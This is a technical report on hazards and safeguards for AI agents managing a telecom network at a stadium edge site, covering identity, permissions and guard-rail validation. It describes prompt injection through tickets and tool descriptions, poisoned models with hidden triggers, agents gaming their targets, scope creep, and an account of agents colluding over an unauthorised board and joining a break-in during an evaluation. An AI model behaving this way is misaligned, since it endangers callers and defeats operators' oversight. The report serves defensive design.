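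The last two columns deserve the most attention. If a mistake can cut off a call in seconds but an engineer needs ten minutes to notice it, watching the agent will not prevent the harm, so some other limit has to stop the action first.

Engineers often rank hazards by multiplying likelihood by severity. Network agents have little operating history from which to estimate likelihood, so a precise score would mostly reflect guesswork. It is safer to rank hazards first by how badly they could hurt people and how long the harm could continue unnoticed, then add likelihoods once the operator has its own records.

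Some rows may lead the operator to drop the agent or give it a smaller job. ETSI's telecom report notes that conventional AI may be enough for many tasks, including fault detection and ticket sorting. Guidance from several government agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, goes further. It recommends that organisations never give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, and use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An operator that followed this advice literally could let an agent summarise tickets but could hardly let one adjust emergency video. The advice covers IT in general, and an operator that departs from it should be able to explain which limits make its own case acceptable.

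### Wrong diagnoses and invented commands

Different faults can produce similar symptoms. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026) presents a language model trained on security specifications to analyse attacks on the fronthaul, the link between a site's radio units and the equipment that processes their signals. To be useful there, a model has to distinguish a forged message from a wrong setting, and a passing fault from a harmless change in load, because each calls for a different response. An agent that mistakes a wrong setting for an attack may cut off a healthy radio unit during a match. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may change the setting and leave the attacker in place.

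An agent can also learn from a wrong diagnosis and repeat the mistake. ETSI describes a language model that writes up each solved ticket as a recommended procedure and feeds the lesson back to the AI. Suppose the stadium agent restarts a radio unit just as a contractor reconnects a loose cable. Service returns, and the agent, unaware of the contractor's repair, records the restart as the fix. It may then restart that unit, and others like it, every time a cable comes loose.

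The agent can make a sound decision and still issue the wrong command. NGMN warns that agentic AI sometimes generates "hallucinated commands", which look right but have no basis in the system's real settings. A command for a cell that does not exist is fairly harmless, since the controller should reject it. A valid but wrong command is more dangerous. If the agent writes cell 141 instead of cell 114, the controller has no basis for rejecting the command. Generated repair scripts carry a related risk. ETSI points out that a language model may write code with security weaknesses even if nobody has tampered with the model, so a repair can restore service but leave an opening for an attacker.

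### Meeting the goal at someone else's expense

An agent can follow its intent exactly as written and still cause harm. Suppose the intent is to keep the delay of emergency video below 15 ms. The agent could achieve this by refusing new video connections when the network gets busy. Refused connections have no delay to measure, so the agent would meet its target even if an arriving ambulance crew got no video. It could also take capacity from ordinary calls, because nobody wrote down that those calls matter, though an engineer would take that for granted.

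NGMN similarly notes that each part of a network can meet its own performance targets while the service that depends on all of them falls short, and that improving one part can make another worse. The hazard list should therefore state, for every intent, what must not deteriorate while the agent pursues it. At the stadium, that would include emergency calls, ordinary calls and service in the surrounding streets. Two agents with sensible but competing goals can cause similar problems.

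### Repeated switching and the AgentxGCore experiments

An agent that checks its results and tries again can also act too often. It may start some equipment, decide a moment later that it is unnecessary, stop it, and then need it again. Each action may look reasonable alone, but customers lose their connections if the agent stops equipment they are using.

Santana and Dias (2026), in *AgentxGCore*, tested agents on a job where this could happen. The agents managed user plane functions (UPFs), the parts of a core network that carry customers' traffic, in an open-source 5G core network at a laboratory in Brazil. Operators can place UPFs at the edge, so an edge agent might do a similar job, though the experiment did not take place at an edge site.

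The system had two agents. A planner read the intents, checked the network's state and wrote a plan if the network was not meeting the intents. An executor judged whether the plan was feasible, chose tools through an MCP server and carried out the plan. The executor also kept a limited memory of recent actions and network states. A separate forecasting model predicted traffic 10 seconds ahead so the agents could prepare before the load arrived.

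The agents received three intents:

1. Keep the downlink traffic of each UPF at around 25 megabytes a second (MB/s).
2. Never run more than three UPFs, add one only when demand rises, and spread users among them.
3. Stop underused UPFs that serve nobody, but always keep one running.

No agent can satisfy all of these intents at every load. Three UPFs at 25 MB/s carry 75 MB/s. If users need 90 MB/s, the agent must overload the UPFs or start a fourth. If they need only 10 MB/s, the one remaining UPF will fall far short of its target. The intents are not ranked, so the language model has to choose which to violate. If load hovers near the point where another UPF becomes worthwhile, the agent could also keep reversing its decision.

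Santana and Dias ran the system with four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. They simulated 21, 34, 55 and 89 users, with traffic taken from cloud gaming, live streaming and video on demand. For each model they measured how long the agents took, how close downlink traffic came to the target, and how long data took to travel to a server and back.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, keeping traffic close to the target and controlling the round-trip time. It took longer with few users than in the other scenarios, which the researchers attribute to fuller use of its tools. The two GPT models finished fastest but missed the traffic target, and the researchers suspect these models used their tools too little. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the simple, continuous work and often overthought it. They sometimes created UPFs that did not shorten the round-trip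 time, especially when there were few users.

Santana and Dias conclude that models with fewer parameters suit this kind of work better. Their results support that only in part, because GPT-4.1 Mini, the smaller of the two GPT models, also missed the target. A more modest reading is that operators can predict little about how an agent will perform a particular job from its speed or reputation. All four models date from 2025, so their ranking matters less than their behaviour. The experiment also compared the language models only with one another, but an operator would want to know whether any of them beat a fixed rule, which might have handled these three intents quite well.

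The researchers' warning is more useful for a hazard list. They say that giving agentic AI full control of the network may lead it to activate and deactivate network functions continuously, interrupting users' data sessions. They base this on differences they saw in how the models made decisions, and on the planning failures and hallucinations that can occur with general-purpose models. They did not report how often sessions broke, so the experiment can't be cited for a failure rate. The warning still gives operators good reason to count function starts, function stops and broken sessions in their own trials.

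Constant checking can also cause problems. Santana and Dias note that each check adds calls to the network's interfaces, and that this traffic could limit how far such a system can grow. An agent that checks more often because the network is performing poorly could make the problem slightly worse.

### One error at many sites

Copies of one model tend to make the same error together, so a hazard list for one stadium also needs to cover failures that could affect other stadiums at the same time. Faulty updates can spread from site to site, and so can a mistaken repair procedure if the agents share their notes. Sites that rent the same language model over the internet can also lose access to it together. Santana and Dias observe that interruptions and request limits at an outside provider can stop a network from responding in time.

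Agents can fail together without any fault in the software. Suppose a storm damages one base station and the agents at neighbouring stations all detect the same rise in load. Each passes users to the next cell along, but that cell is filling up too. A test with one agent would never show this failure, because it comes from many copies making the same reasonable decision at once.

### What a faulty change can do to emergency calls

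An outage at the Australian operator Optus on 18 September 2025 began with a routine firewall upgrade. Calls to the emergency number, 000, failed across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. The fault lasted more than half a day and blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and the authorities linked deaths to it. No AI agent was involved, but operators would like agents to handle routine changes of this kind.

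Ordinary calls continued to connect, so Optus's monitoring did not raise the alarm, and customers noticed the failure first. An agent that judged its work by the share of all calls that succeeded could easily have missed the failure too. If 20 of the 100,000 calls made around the stadium in an afternoon are emergency calls, and all 20 fail, the overall success rate falls by only 0.02 percentage points, and the agent would probably record the change as successful.

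For each change an agent may make, the hazard list should state whether the change could affect emergency calls and how the operator would discover the problem before a caller did. This includes changes that seem unrelated to calls, such as a firewall upgrade.

### Attacks

The most important attacks on an agent exploit what it reads and whom it trusts. ETSI considers language models that sort customers' tickets to be at high risk of prompt injection, because any customer can write text that the model will read. Logs can also contain hidden instructions. Even a model that can't do any damage itself is a risk, because another system that receives its output may carry out the instructions. At the stadium, an agent that only summarises tickets could pass a planted instruction to the agent that controls capacity.

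An attacker can also alter measurements. According to ETSI, changes too small for people to notice can lead a model to classify abnormal behaviour as normal with high confidence. Altered measurements could make an agent move phones to worse cells, make a healthy part look as if it is about to fail, or hide a real fault until the part fails. The false alarm may be only a distraction to keep engineers busy while the attacker works elsewhere.

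**Poisoned models** are harder to detect. An attacker who manipulates the training data can produce a model that works well in general but ignores one kind of malicious activity, or overloads certain cells when a particular trigger appears. ETSI warns that such a model may appear to pass safety tests. Good average accuracy is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned, since the tests may never include the trigger.

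**Impersonation** becomes possible when agents accept requests from one another. ITU lists identity spoofing and prompt injection among the key risks of agentic AI. At the stadium, software posing as the ambulance service's agent could get priority. The operator's own staff can create a related problem by accident, for example by connecting a trial agent to the network and forgetting to remove it. NGMN told Fierce Network that without agent identities, operators risk having unapproved agents that nobody can trace.

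**Tools** can mislead the agents that use them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which writes identity standards, explains that a malicious MCP server can describe its tools in a way that persuades an agent to reveal secrets or run harmful code. A tool may also be safe when the operator approves it and become unsafe later. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on the general-purpose AI products Claude Desktop and Cursor, though not on telecom equipment.

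**Tampering at the site** can compromise an agent even if its model has no flaws. At a stadium, for example, several people may hold keys to the equipment room, and cleaners or contractors may come and go on match days. Someone inside could replace the stored model, copy the agent's passwords or connect a device that supplies false measurements. Any of these would be harder to detect if that person first cut the link to the control centre.

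The more steps an agent performs, the more of these attacks apply to it. ETSI makes this point about systems that protect a promised level of service. Such a system finds the cause of a problem, chooses a remedy and carries it out, so it is open to attacks on each of those steps.

### How the published lists differ

An operator that works from a single published list of threats will probably miss some, because each list has a different purpose. O-RAN's security group, Working Group 11, starts from the network platform. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026), a review of research, reports that the group's updates have added AI threats to O-RAN's risk analysis, and have added model integrity and confidentiality and protection against poisoned data to the security requirements.

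ETSI's report groups attacks by the job the AI does, such as finding faults or balancing load, which is convenient for an operator that knows what its agent will do. It classifies the techniques using NIST categories: supply chain attacks, manipulated inputs, poisoned training data, extraction of private information and prompt injection. But its chapter on attacks, published in June 2025, has no entry for impostor agents or for tampering at a site.

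TM Forum's IG1463, *Security Considerations for Agentic AI in Autonomous Networks*, deals specifically with agents and, according to NGMN, lists several of their security risks. TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project that builds on IG1463 and names four risks of its own: impostor agents, prompt injection, lateral movement (using access to one system to reach others) and scope creep (gradually taking on work beyond the original task). At the stadium, scope creep might mean that an agent approved to balance load starts changing security settings because that helps it meet its target.

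| Starting point | What it adds to the stadium's list |
|---|---|
| O-RAN Working Group 11 | Theft or alteration of the model, and poisoned data |
| ETSI | Attacks on each job, such as false diagnoses and overloaded cells |
| TM Forum project | Impostors, movement between systems and work outside the agent's task |
| The operator's own inspection | Keys, locks, cables, visitors and local emergency services |

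ETSI's report and the TM Forum project both include prompt injection, so the operator can hardly justify leaving it out. But all three bodies wrote these lists with security in mind, so an operator that copies them will have good entries for attacks and few for accidental failures, such as an agent that prioritizes video over emergency calls.

### What incidents have shown so far

The clearest recent case of agents exceeding their limits is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined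 the attack. In METR's judgement, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

If METR's account is right, agents can find ways to communicate that their owners did not intend, and can use harmful means to learn how they are scored. An operator should therefore test any claim that its agents are isolated from one another. The share of agents that joined the attack cannot be used to estimate how often telecom agents would behave this way, because OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems, and a load-balancing agent may run a much smaller model with only a few tools.

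ETSI's report and TM Forum's account of its project describe no comparable case from a live telecom network. Neither was meant to collect incidents, so this is weak evidence that none has occurred. Operators may also record an outage as a "configuration error" without noting whether a person, a script or an agent made the change. Until they record that distinction, estimates of how often agents cause outages will rest largely on judgement.

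## Establishing which agent is acting and what it is permitted to do

An operator can trace an outage to an agent only if the agent acts under its own name, and many agents don't. The OpenID Foundation told NIST in March 2026 that the most pressing security threat to AI agents is the common practice of people lending them their own passwords, keys and session cookies. Audit records then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. If the load agent at the stadium logs in as the duty engineer and lowers the priority of emergency video, the log will attribute the change to her.

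Knowing who the agent is does not settle what it may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the holder is authorised to take. The operator therefore has six jobs:

1. Register the agent and its owner.
2. Give each running copy a cryptographic identity.
3. Verify that the site's software and the model are unaltered.
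4. Issue a short-lived permission for one task.
5. Check the permission at every call.
6. Revoke it when the task ends or something looks wrong.

### Registering the agent

An agent needs an entry in a register before it receives any credentials. The entry should give the agent's name, site and model version, the tools it may call, and the tasks the operator has approved it for. It should also name an owner who answers for the agent and can have it stopped at any hour. A staffed role works better than an individual, who may change jobs. NGMN wants operators to keep similar details authenticated and up to date, since other agents will use them to decide where to send a task.

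How long an agent's identity should last is not settled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last for only one task. NGMN prefers a stable identity, so that an agent's history stays attached to it. An operator can combine the two approaches by keeping the agent's name fixed and letting its credentials expire.

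If an agent keeps its name when an update changes its model, the name can mislead, because a good record earned with the old model is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The register should tie the record to the version, and an update should suspend the agent's permissions until the new version passes its tests. This matters more if operators adopt NGMN's proposal to base access on reputation scores. NGMN says the industry is still debating how to measure trust in these systems.

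NGMN told Fierce Network that it cannot see how far operators already use agent identities. An assessor should therefore ask to see the register and compare it with what is running.

### Giving each copy its own identity

The operator next gives the agent a private key and a matching public key. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, and anyone who holds the public key can check the signature. A certificate signed by the operator links the public key to the agent's name, so an impostor that copies the name cannot produce the signature.

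Each copy of the agent needs its own key. If 10,000 sites shared one, a thief who opened a single cabinet could impersonate them all, and the operator could not cancel the stolen key without stopping every site. The private key should stay in a security chip that signs messages but never releases the key.

SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying running software, can automate much of this. A SPIFFE identity combines the name of a trust domain, such as the operator, with a path such as "stadium-3/load-agent". SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, checks the machine and the running software, then issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically, so nobody has to leave a permanent password in the equipment room. The operator still has to run the load agent and the energy agent as separate processes under separate accounts, or SPIRE may be unable to tell them apart.

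### Proving that the site and the model are unaltered

A valid key proves little about which agent is acting if someone has replaced the software that uses the key. Someone could do this to a device in an unguarded cabinet, and engineers have four main defences against it.

**Secure boot** protects a machine's start-up. Code fixed in the hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the machine stops or starts a recovery program.

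**Attestation** lets a remote computer check which software a machine loaded at startup. As each program loads, the machine stores a fingerprint of it in its security chip, and any change to the program changes the fingerprint. The remote computer sends a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints together with that number. The remote computer then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an earlier valid response. If the operator requires a machine to pass a new check before issuing its identity certificate, a machine with altered software won't receive one.

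**Signed models** extend the protection to the AI. The vendor signs the model's files, the operator adds its own signature after testing, and the site loads only files that carry both signatures. The signed package should also include the agent's standing instructions, tool descriptions and settings, because they affect its behaviour too. A version compressed to fit a small edge server is a different file, so it needs its own tests and signature. If the operator rents a model over the internet, it usually has to trust the provider about which model was used.

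Signed updates need a version number as well as a signature. Otherwise, an attacker could install an old release with a known flaw, since its signature is genuine. The machine should refuse any release below a minimum version. That rule can also stop the operator from rolling back a bad update, so the operator should raise the minimum past the last good version only after confirming that the new release works.

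These defences have gaps at an exposed site. Machines usually fingerprint software when it loads, so an attack on a program already in memory may go unnoticed until the next restart. Someone who connects a device to a measurement cable can feed false readings to intact software. Security researchers have read encryption keys from the wires between a separate security chip and the processor. Locks, tamper switches and security functions built into the processor are therefore still worth paying for.

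Attestation can show that the software is unaltered, but not that its decisions are sound. Every check will pass if an attacker poisoned the model during training and the vendor signed it without noticing. The checks will also pass for a model that nobody has tampered with but that misclassifies a failing cable as a crowd surge.

Secure boot and signing are mature enough for an operator to require them in a contract today, but the telecom industry has yet to define how they should apply to agents. NGMN says that a future "zero-trust" scheme, which would check every request wherever it comes from, should cover software provenance and attestation during operation, among other things.

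### Issuing a permission for one task

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, for only as long as it needs them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that early users of agents are instead sharing their own credentials, handing out keys that stay valid for months, and granting broad access because it gets a trial working quickly. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and people often leave keys in settings files and logs.

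Giving broad access to an agent is riskier than giving it to an ordinary script, because an agent may try several ways to reach its goal, including using tools nobody expected it to use. NIST adds that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more power. An operator should therefore search the edge server for old passwords before installing the agent.

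When nobody can predict an agent's steps, it is hard to grant only the permissions its task needs. Booth and colleagues pose this problem to industry as an open question. NGMN addresses it by requiring the agent to break its intent into specific technical actions and prove that it has the right to perform each one. The stadium agent could start with read-only permission. When its plan calls for a change, it would request permission for that change from a token service, a program that issues short-lived permissions. The token service should decide using ordinary code and a fixed list of rules, because a trick that works on the agent's language model could also work on a second one.

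Asking a person to approve each request soon stops working as a safeguard. NIST compares the effect to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the victim approves one out of habit. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. For instance, the engineer could approve waking any of five named cells before the match, and the token service could then issue each permission without calling her.

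Shortening a permission's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, but the agent must renew it more often. If expiry is the only way to end a permission, a stolen five-minute permission may remain usable for up to five minutes. If agents at 10,000 sites each renew one permission every five minutes, the token service handles about 33 requests a second. One-minute permissions would raise that to about 167. The load is manageable, but each renewal needs a working link, so the operator has to plan for permissions that expire during an outage.

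### Checking every call

The system that receives a command has to check that the agent has permission to send it, because an agent that checks its own permission may get it wrong. A controller can verify the permission's signature and expiry time locally, typically in less than a millisecond. Asking a central server adds a round trip, which may be too slow for the near-real-time RIC. The commands that an xApp sends to a base station over the E2 interface don't carry such permissions, so the practical choice there is to authorise a policy with a range of values and have ordinary code in the controller enforce the range on each command.

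TM Forum's *If you can't prove it, you can't sell it* describes a proof of concept in which a single checkpoint compares every request from a person or agent with one set of rules before it reaches ordering, inventory or performance systems. The checkpoint logs the identity, role, permission, target and outcome for each decision, along with the policy behind it. In one demonstration, only users in the EU could see sensitive performance figures for Germany. In another, only members of an approved group could change the settings of critical infrastructure.

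The same project uses an AI agent to read laws and contracts and propose new access rules, but the agent cannot put them into force. The identity system tests each proposal in a dry run, and a person approves the high-risk ones. The team also feeds the agent conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. In that article, Steffen Krippner of Vodafone says the agent can finish in a day what would typically take an engineer several weeks. Neither account gives the error rate for the proposed rules or the delay the checkpoint adds. If a single checkpoint fails, it can block every change in the network, so an edge site would need a local copy of the rules.

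Vodafone applies a similar idea to tools. TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* reports that the company keeps a catalogue of trusted MCP servers and sends agents' calls to outside servers through a gateway, where it can enforce and audit access rules. The gateway could also compare each tool's description with the approved one and block the tool if they differ.

TM Forum's guidebook GB1087, *Agentic Interaction Security in Telecommunications*, is the telecom document closest to this subject. It had reached version 3.0.0 by July 2026. The access-control project aligns its design with GB1087, and TM Forum's *Turning agentic AI into a safe, scalable operational capability* lists the guidebook among the references for a customer-care project. According to NGMN, GB1087 acknowledges the gap in identity standards but does not close it. A vendor that claims to be "aligned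 with GB1087" should therefore say which sections it followed and show the tests.

### Revoking an agent's access

To revoke an agent's access, the operator suspends its entry in the register, stops issuing permissions to it and sends the controllers a list of existing permissions to refuse. The operator must also cancel any permissions that other agents obtained at that agent's request. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, a standard for managing identities across systems, to create, update and revoke agents' identities.

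Revoking an agent's access doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. A cell it woke stays awake and a half-finished change remains incomplete, so the owner needs a cleanup procedure. The operator should also measure how long revocation takes at a real site, from the decision to revoke until the controller first rejects one of the agent's commands.

### When one agent asks another

Delegation can let people exceed their own permissions. Suppose the duty engineer tells the load agent to keep emergency video working during the match. The load agent needs cell 114, which is asleep, so it asks the energy agent to wake the cell. The energy agent may wake or switch off any cell in the city, but the engineer may only wake cells, and only those around the stadium.

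If the controller checks only the energy agent's rights, the engineer could use the two agents to switch off a cell across town. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with wide powers uses them for someone who lacks them. The remedy is to allow only what everyone in the chain may do:

**Permission = engineer's rights ∩ load agent's rights ∩ energy agent's rights ∩ limits of the task**

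The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Adding another agent to the chain can therefore shrink the permission but never enlarge it. In practice the request would go as follows:

1. The engineer signs in and approves the intent. The token service gives the load agent a permission that names them both and allows it to ask for cells 112 to 116 to wake, until the match ends.
2. The load agent sends this permission to the energy agent with its request for cell 114.
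3. The energy agent exchanges it at the token service for a new permission addressed to the controller. The service works out the overlap and allows one action on one cell for five minutes.
4. The energy agent sends the command and signs it with its own private key. The controller checks the permission and wakes the cell.

The new permission might contain the fields below. Their names come from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password, and from related specifications. The values are invented.

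| Field | Value | What it tells the controller |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The operator's token service | Who granted the permission |
| `sub` (subject) | Duty engineer 27 | Whose authority the agents are using |
| `act` (actor) | Energy agent at stadium 3, with the load agent nested inside | Which agent is acting, and which one asked it to |
| `aud` (audience) | Northern RAN controller | Which system may accept the permission |
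| `authorization_details` | Wake cell 114 | The permitted action and target |
| `exp` (expiry) | 19:05 | When to stop accepting it |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the energy agent's public key | Whose signature the command must carry |
| `jti` (token ID) | 8f31 | Whether someone has used this permission before |
| `txn` (transaction) | Match 412 | Which other permissions belong to the same task |

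If the energy agent writes cell 141 by mistake, the controller can now refuse the command. It will also refuse a command to switch off cell 114. A thief who copies the permission cannot use it without the energy agent's private key.

The weak point is the exchange in step 3. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, a token can record the whole chain of agents, but the earlier agents are listed for information only. Access depends on the current actor and the token's main fields. The standard also leaves the token service to decide whether the new permission is narrower than the old one, so the operator has to program the overlap rule and test it with requests that should fail. According to NIST, work on a newer specification called Transaction Tokens includes looking at ways to ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.

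Often no person starts the chain. If an alarm triggers the load agent, the `sub` field should identify the standing intent that the operator approved and the role that owns it. Naming the last engineer who logged in would recreate the problem of shared credentials.

### OAuth, SPIFFE and verifiable credentials

The leading techniques serve different purposes, so an operator may need more than one. The least familiar, the verifiable credential, is a signed statement that an agent carries, such as "this agent may request capacity for the ambulance service". The recipient can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

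| Technique | What it provides | What it leaves unsolved across operators |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 with extensions | A short-lived permission for specific actions | Whose token service to trust, and what each action name means |
| SPIFFE | A verified identity for running software | What the identified agent may do, and how carefully the other operator checked its machine |
| Verifiable credentials | Portable proof of a role or right | Which issuers to trust, how quickly a cancellation reaches every site, and how to narrow authority at each handover |

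Within a single operator, SPIFFE for identity and OAuth for permissions seem the sensible choice. NIST names both as suitable for agents inside an organisation. Two OAuth extensions are worth including in the contract. Rich Authorization Requests supplies the detailed `authorization_details` field, and DPoP ties a permission to the holder's key. The operator still has to define "wake cell" and every other action itself, because Rich Authorization Requests does not include a telecom vocabulary.

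Verifiable credentials add little when the same company issues and checks them. They are more attractive at a shared stadium, where one operator may receive requests from agents it never registered. SpruceID, which sells software for these credentials, argues that they suit delegation between agents.

The overlap rule fails between operators. Suppose the stadium's load agent asks a rival operator's agent to take some of its users. The duty engineer has no rights on the rival's network, so the overlap is empty and the request is always refused. The right to ask comes from a contract between the companies, and none of the three techniques can determine what that contract allows. Fayad (2026), in *Approaches to Agentic AI Identity Management*, told an ITU workshop that existing identity models were not built for chains of delegation that cross organisations. Glover, in *Digital Identity for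 Agentic Systems*, says that companies need to establish under what conditions an agent may act, as well as whom it represents.

NIST's project on agent identity will not settle these questions soon. Its concept paper considers OAuth, SPIFFE, MCP, SCIM and a few other standards for agents inside one organisation. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and its possible test cases are office work, security analysis and software development. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide with example designs. The ITU focus group on agent identity has only just started work.

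Until then, an operator should stop other companies' agents at a gateway. The gateway can accept a few operations that the companies agreed on beforehand, such as "take up to 200 users for ten minutes", and issue the operator's own permission for each. This is somewhat less flexible, but the operator's controllers never have to interpret another company's credentials.

### When an authorised agent is misled

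None of these measures stops someone from hiding an instruction in a repair ticket. The load agent can pass attestation, present a genuine certificate and hold a valid permission, and still follow a hidden instruction to lower the priority of emergency video. Gorlla (2026), speaking for the AI company CTGT in *Identity is not enough*, argues that a verified and authorized agent can still be wrong. Gorlla wants a further check on whether an agent's outputs stayed within its permissions, and says that no shared standard for one exists. Even that check would miss harm an agent does while acting within its permissions.

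Identity and permissions still limit the damage. If the agent's only current permission is to wake cell 114, the planted instruction about video fails. This works only if the permission comes from the intent the engineer approved. If the token service grants whatever the agent requests, an attacker who controls the agent's reasoning also controls its permissions.

Andreas Lewitzki and Dennis Sehalic, architects at Telenor Sweden, told TM Forum that they expect future telecom systems to clearly separate services "that can change things and those that can only see things". Sehalic also wants to prevent agents in different clouds from communicating directly, and to match each agent's role to particular tools and data. He doubts that Level 4 autonomy can be achieved securely unless operators can classify and control the individual parts.

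At the stadium, one service could read tickets and alarms but have no permission to change the network. A second could change settings but have no access to the text of tickets. The first service would send the second only a short form containing a cell number and a fault code from a fixed list. The form can't carry the attacker's sentence, although that sentence might still cause the first service to choose the wrong code. The second service may also choose a worse remedy because it has less information about the situation. Read access needs limits too, since subscribers' locations are sensitive even if the agent can't change anything.

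An operator that cannot rebuild its systems can still separate its read-only MCP tools from those that make changes, and give each group its own server and identity. An agent could still do harm within its permissions. For example, if the load agent may set emergency video to any priority from 1 to 10, it could be misled into choosing the lowest. Allowing it only to raise the priority would prevent this, but it could not then restore the old setting after the match, so the operator would need an ordinary timer to do that.

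## Setting limits on what an agent may do alone

A permission list sets out which commands an agent may send, but the same command can be harmless at one cell and dangerous at another. Suppose the energy agent may put idle cells to sleep. Several cells overlap around the stadium, so on a day without a match, nobody loses service if one of them sleeps. A cell in a valley outside the city may be just as idle but be the only one through which people there can reach emergency services. The agent has permission to put either cell to sleep, and both commands would carry a valid signature.

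Even if the operator left the valley cell off the list, the list would soon be out of date. If a storm takes down one of two overlapping cells, the other becomes the only cell in its area, and a permission that was harmless before the storm becomes dangerous. The operator therefore needs a check at the moment of action, based on the network's current state and the service at stake.

### The Guard Rail Validation proposal

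Sharma (2026) proposes such a check in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*. Sharma works for Ericsson and published the design in July 2026, hoping that 3GPP will later standardise it. Under 3GPP's current specification for managing AI, an operator can test a model beforehand or switch it off completely. According to Sharma, the operator cannot use the specification to stop one bad decision while letting the model's other decisions through.

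Guard Rail Validation puts a checking program between the agent's decision and the command that carries it out. The program first scores the decision on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 one network element; 2 several; 3 a slice; 4 the whole network | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 read; 1 configure; 2 activate; 3 deactivate; 4 shut down | 1 |
| Service affected | 1 sensors and meters; 2 ordinary mobile broadband; 3 ultra-reliable, low-delay service; 4 emergency service | 1.5 |
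| Agent's mode | 0 advisory; 1 supervised; 2 autonomous | 1 |
| Reversibility | 0 immediate; 1 delayed; 2 irreversible | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 normal; 1 frequent changes to the same setting; 2 contradictory changes, or a burst from many agents | 1.5 |

It then multiplies each score *d* by its weight *w* and adds up the results:

**S = Σ w·d = scope + type + 1.5 × service + mode + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern**

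The highest possible total is 21. The total determines which check the decision must pass.

| Total | Level | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | None; the program only logs the action |
| 5–8 | Medium | Ordinary code checks the value, the rate of change and any hard constraints |
| 9–12 | High | One independent validator must agree |
| 13 or more | Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three if the action affects emergency service |

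A validator here can be a different AI model, a rule checker or an existing network function. It returns a verdict of safe, unsafe (with a reason) or uncertain. Only the operator can appoint validators, and an agent can't validate its own decisions. If a single validator returns "uncertain" or doesn't respond in time, the operator's policy determines whether to delay the action, reduce its scope or pass it to a person. The program also compares the decision with other pending ones, to detect agents working against one another, and records the outcome.

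Some totals, such as 8.5 and 12.5, fall between the printed bands because two of the weights are 1.5. Sharma's algorithm compares the total with the minimum for each level, so a total of 12.5 gets the check for the High level.

The design has some sensible features. The program looks up the type of action in the network's own data model, so a compromised agent cannot pass off a shutdown as a reading. An agent's past successes don't lower its score either, which avoids a mistake that contributed to a national outage in Canada.

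### The idle cell that carries emergency service

Sharma illustrates the framework with a case like the one in the valley. An energy-saving rApp finds a cell with no traffic and decides to deactivate it. The cell is the only one in its area that provides the emergency slice. The agent works autonomously, the action affects one cell, and reactivating the cell would take some time:

**S = 1 + 3 + 1.5 × 4 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 13**

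Sharma writes that the total exceeds the threshold for Critical, but the total only just reaches it. Three validators therefore examine the decision. The first applies a rule about load and approves the action because the cell is idle. The second, a machine-learning model, rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage there. The third checks the operator's commitments on minimum coverage and also rejects it. The action needs approval from all three, so the program blocks it and notifies the operator.

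If the operator switches the agent from autonomous to supervised mode, the mode scores 1 instead of 2, the total falls to 12, and a single validator decides. If that validator is the one that looked only at load, it approves the action and the area loses its emergency service. Sharma does not specify which validator should handle such a case.

A supervised agent presumably scores lower because a person is watching it. But people in the valley lose the same service in either mode, and the supervisor may be watching many other agents. An operator that adopts the framework should send every deactivation affecting emergency service to the strictest check, whatever the mode. The framework lets operators do this by setting separate thresholds for each type of slice.

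The same formula gives some odd results for other actions. The totals below assume that the agent is autonomous, and that priority changes affect a whole slice and can be reversed immediately.

| Action | Calculation | Total | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivate an idle broadband cell | 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 | 10 | One validator |
| Lower the priority of emergency video | 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 12 | One validator |
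| Restore that priority a few minutes later | 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 3 | 15 | All three validators |
| Change one setting that the data model doesn't list | 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 7 | Limits on values, if any exist |

Sharma expects routine energy saving to proceed unimpeded, but the framework requires a validator's approval even for saving energy at an ordinary idle cell. The first row also applies to networks without slices, where the framework treats every cell as ordinary broadband. In such a network, the valley cell would score 10 instead of 13, even though emergency calls still depend on it.

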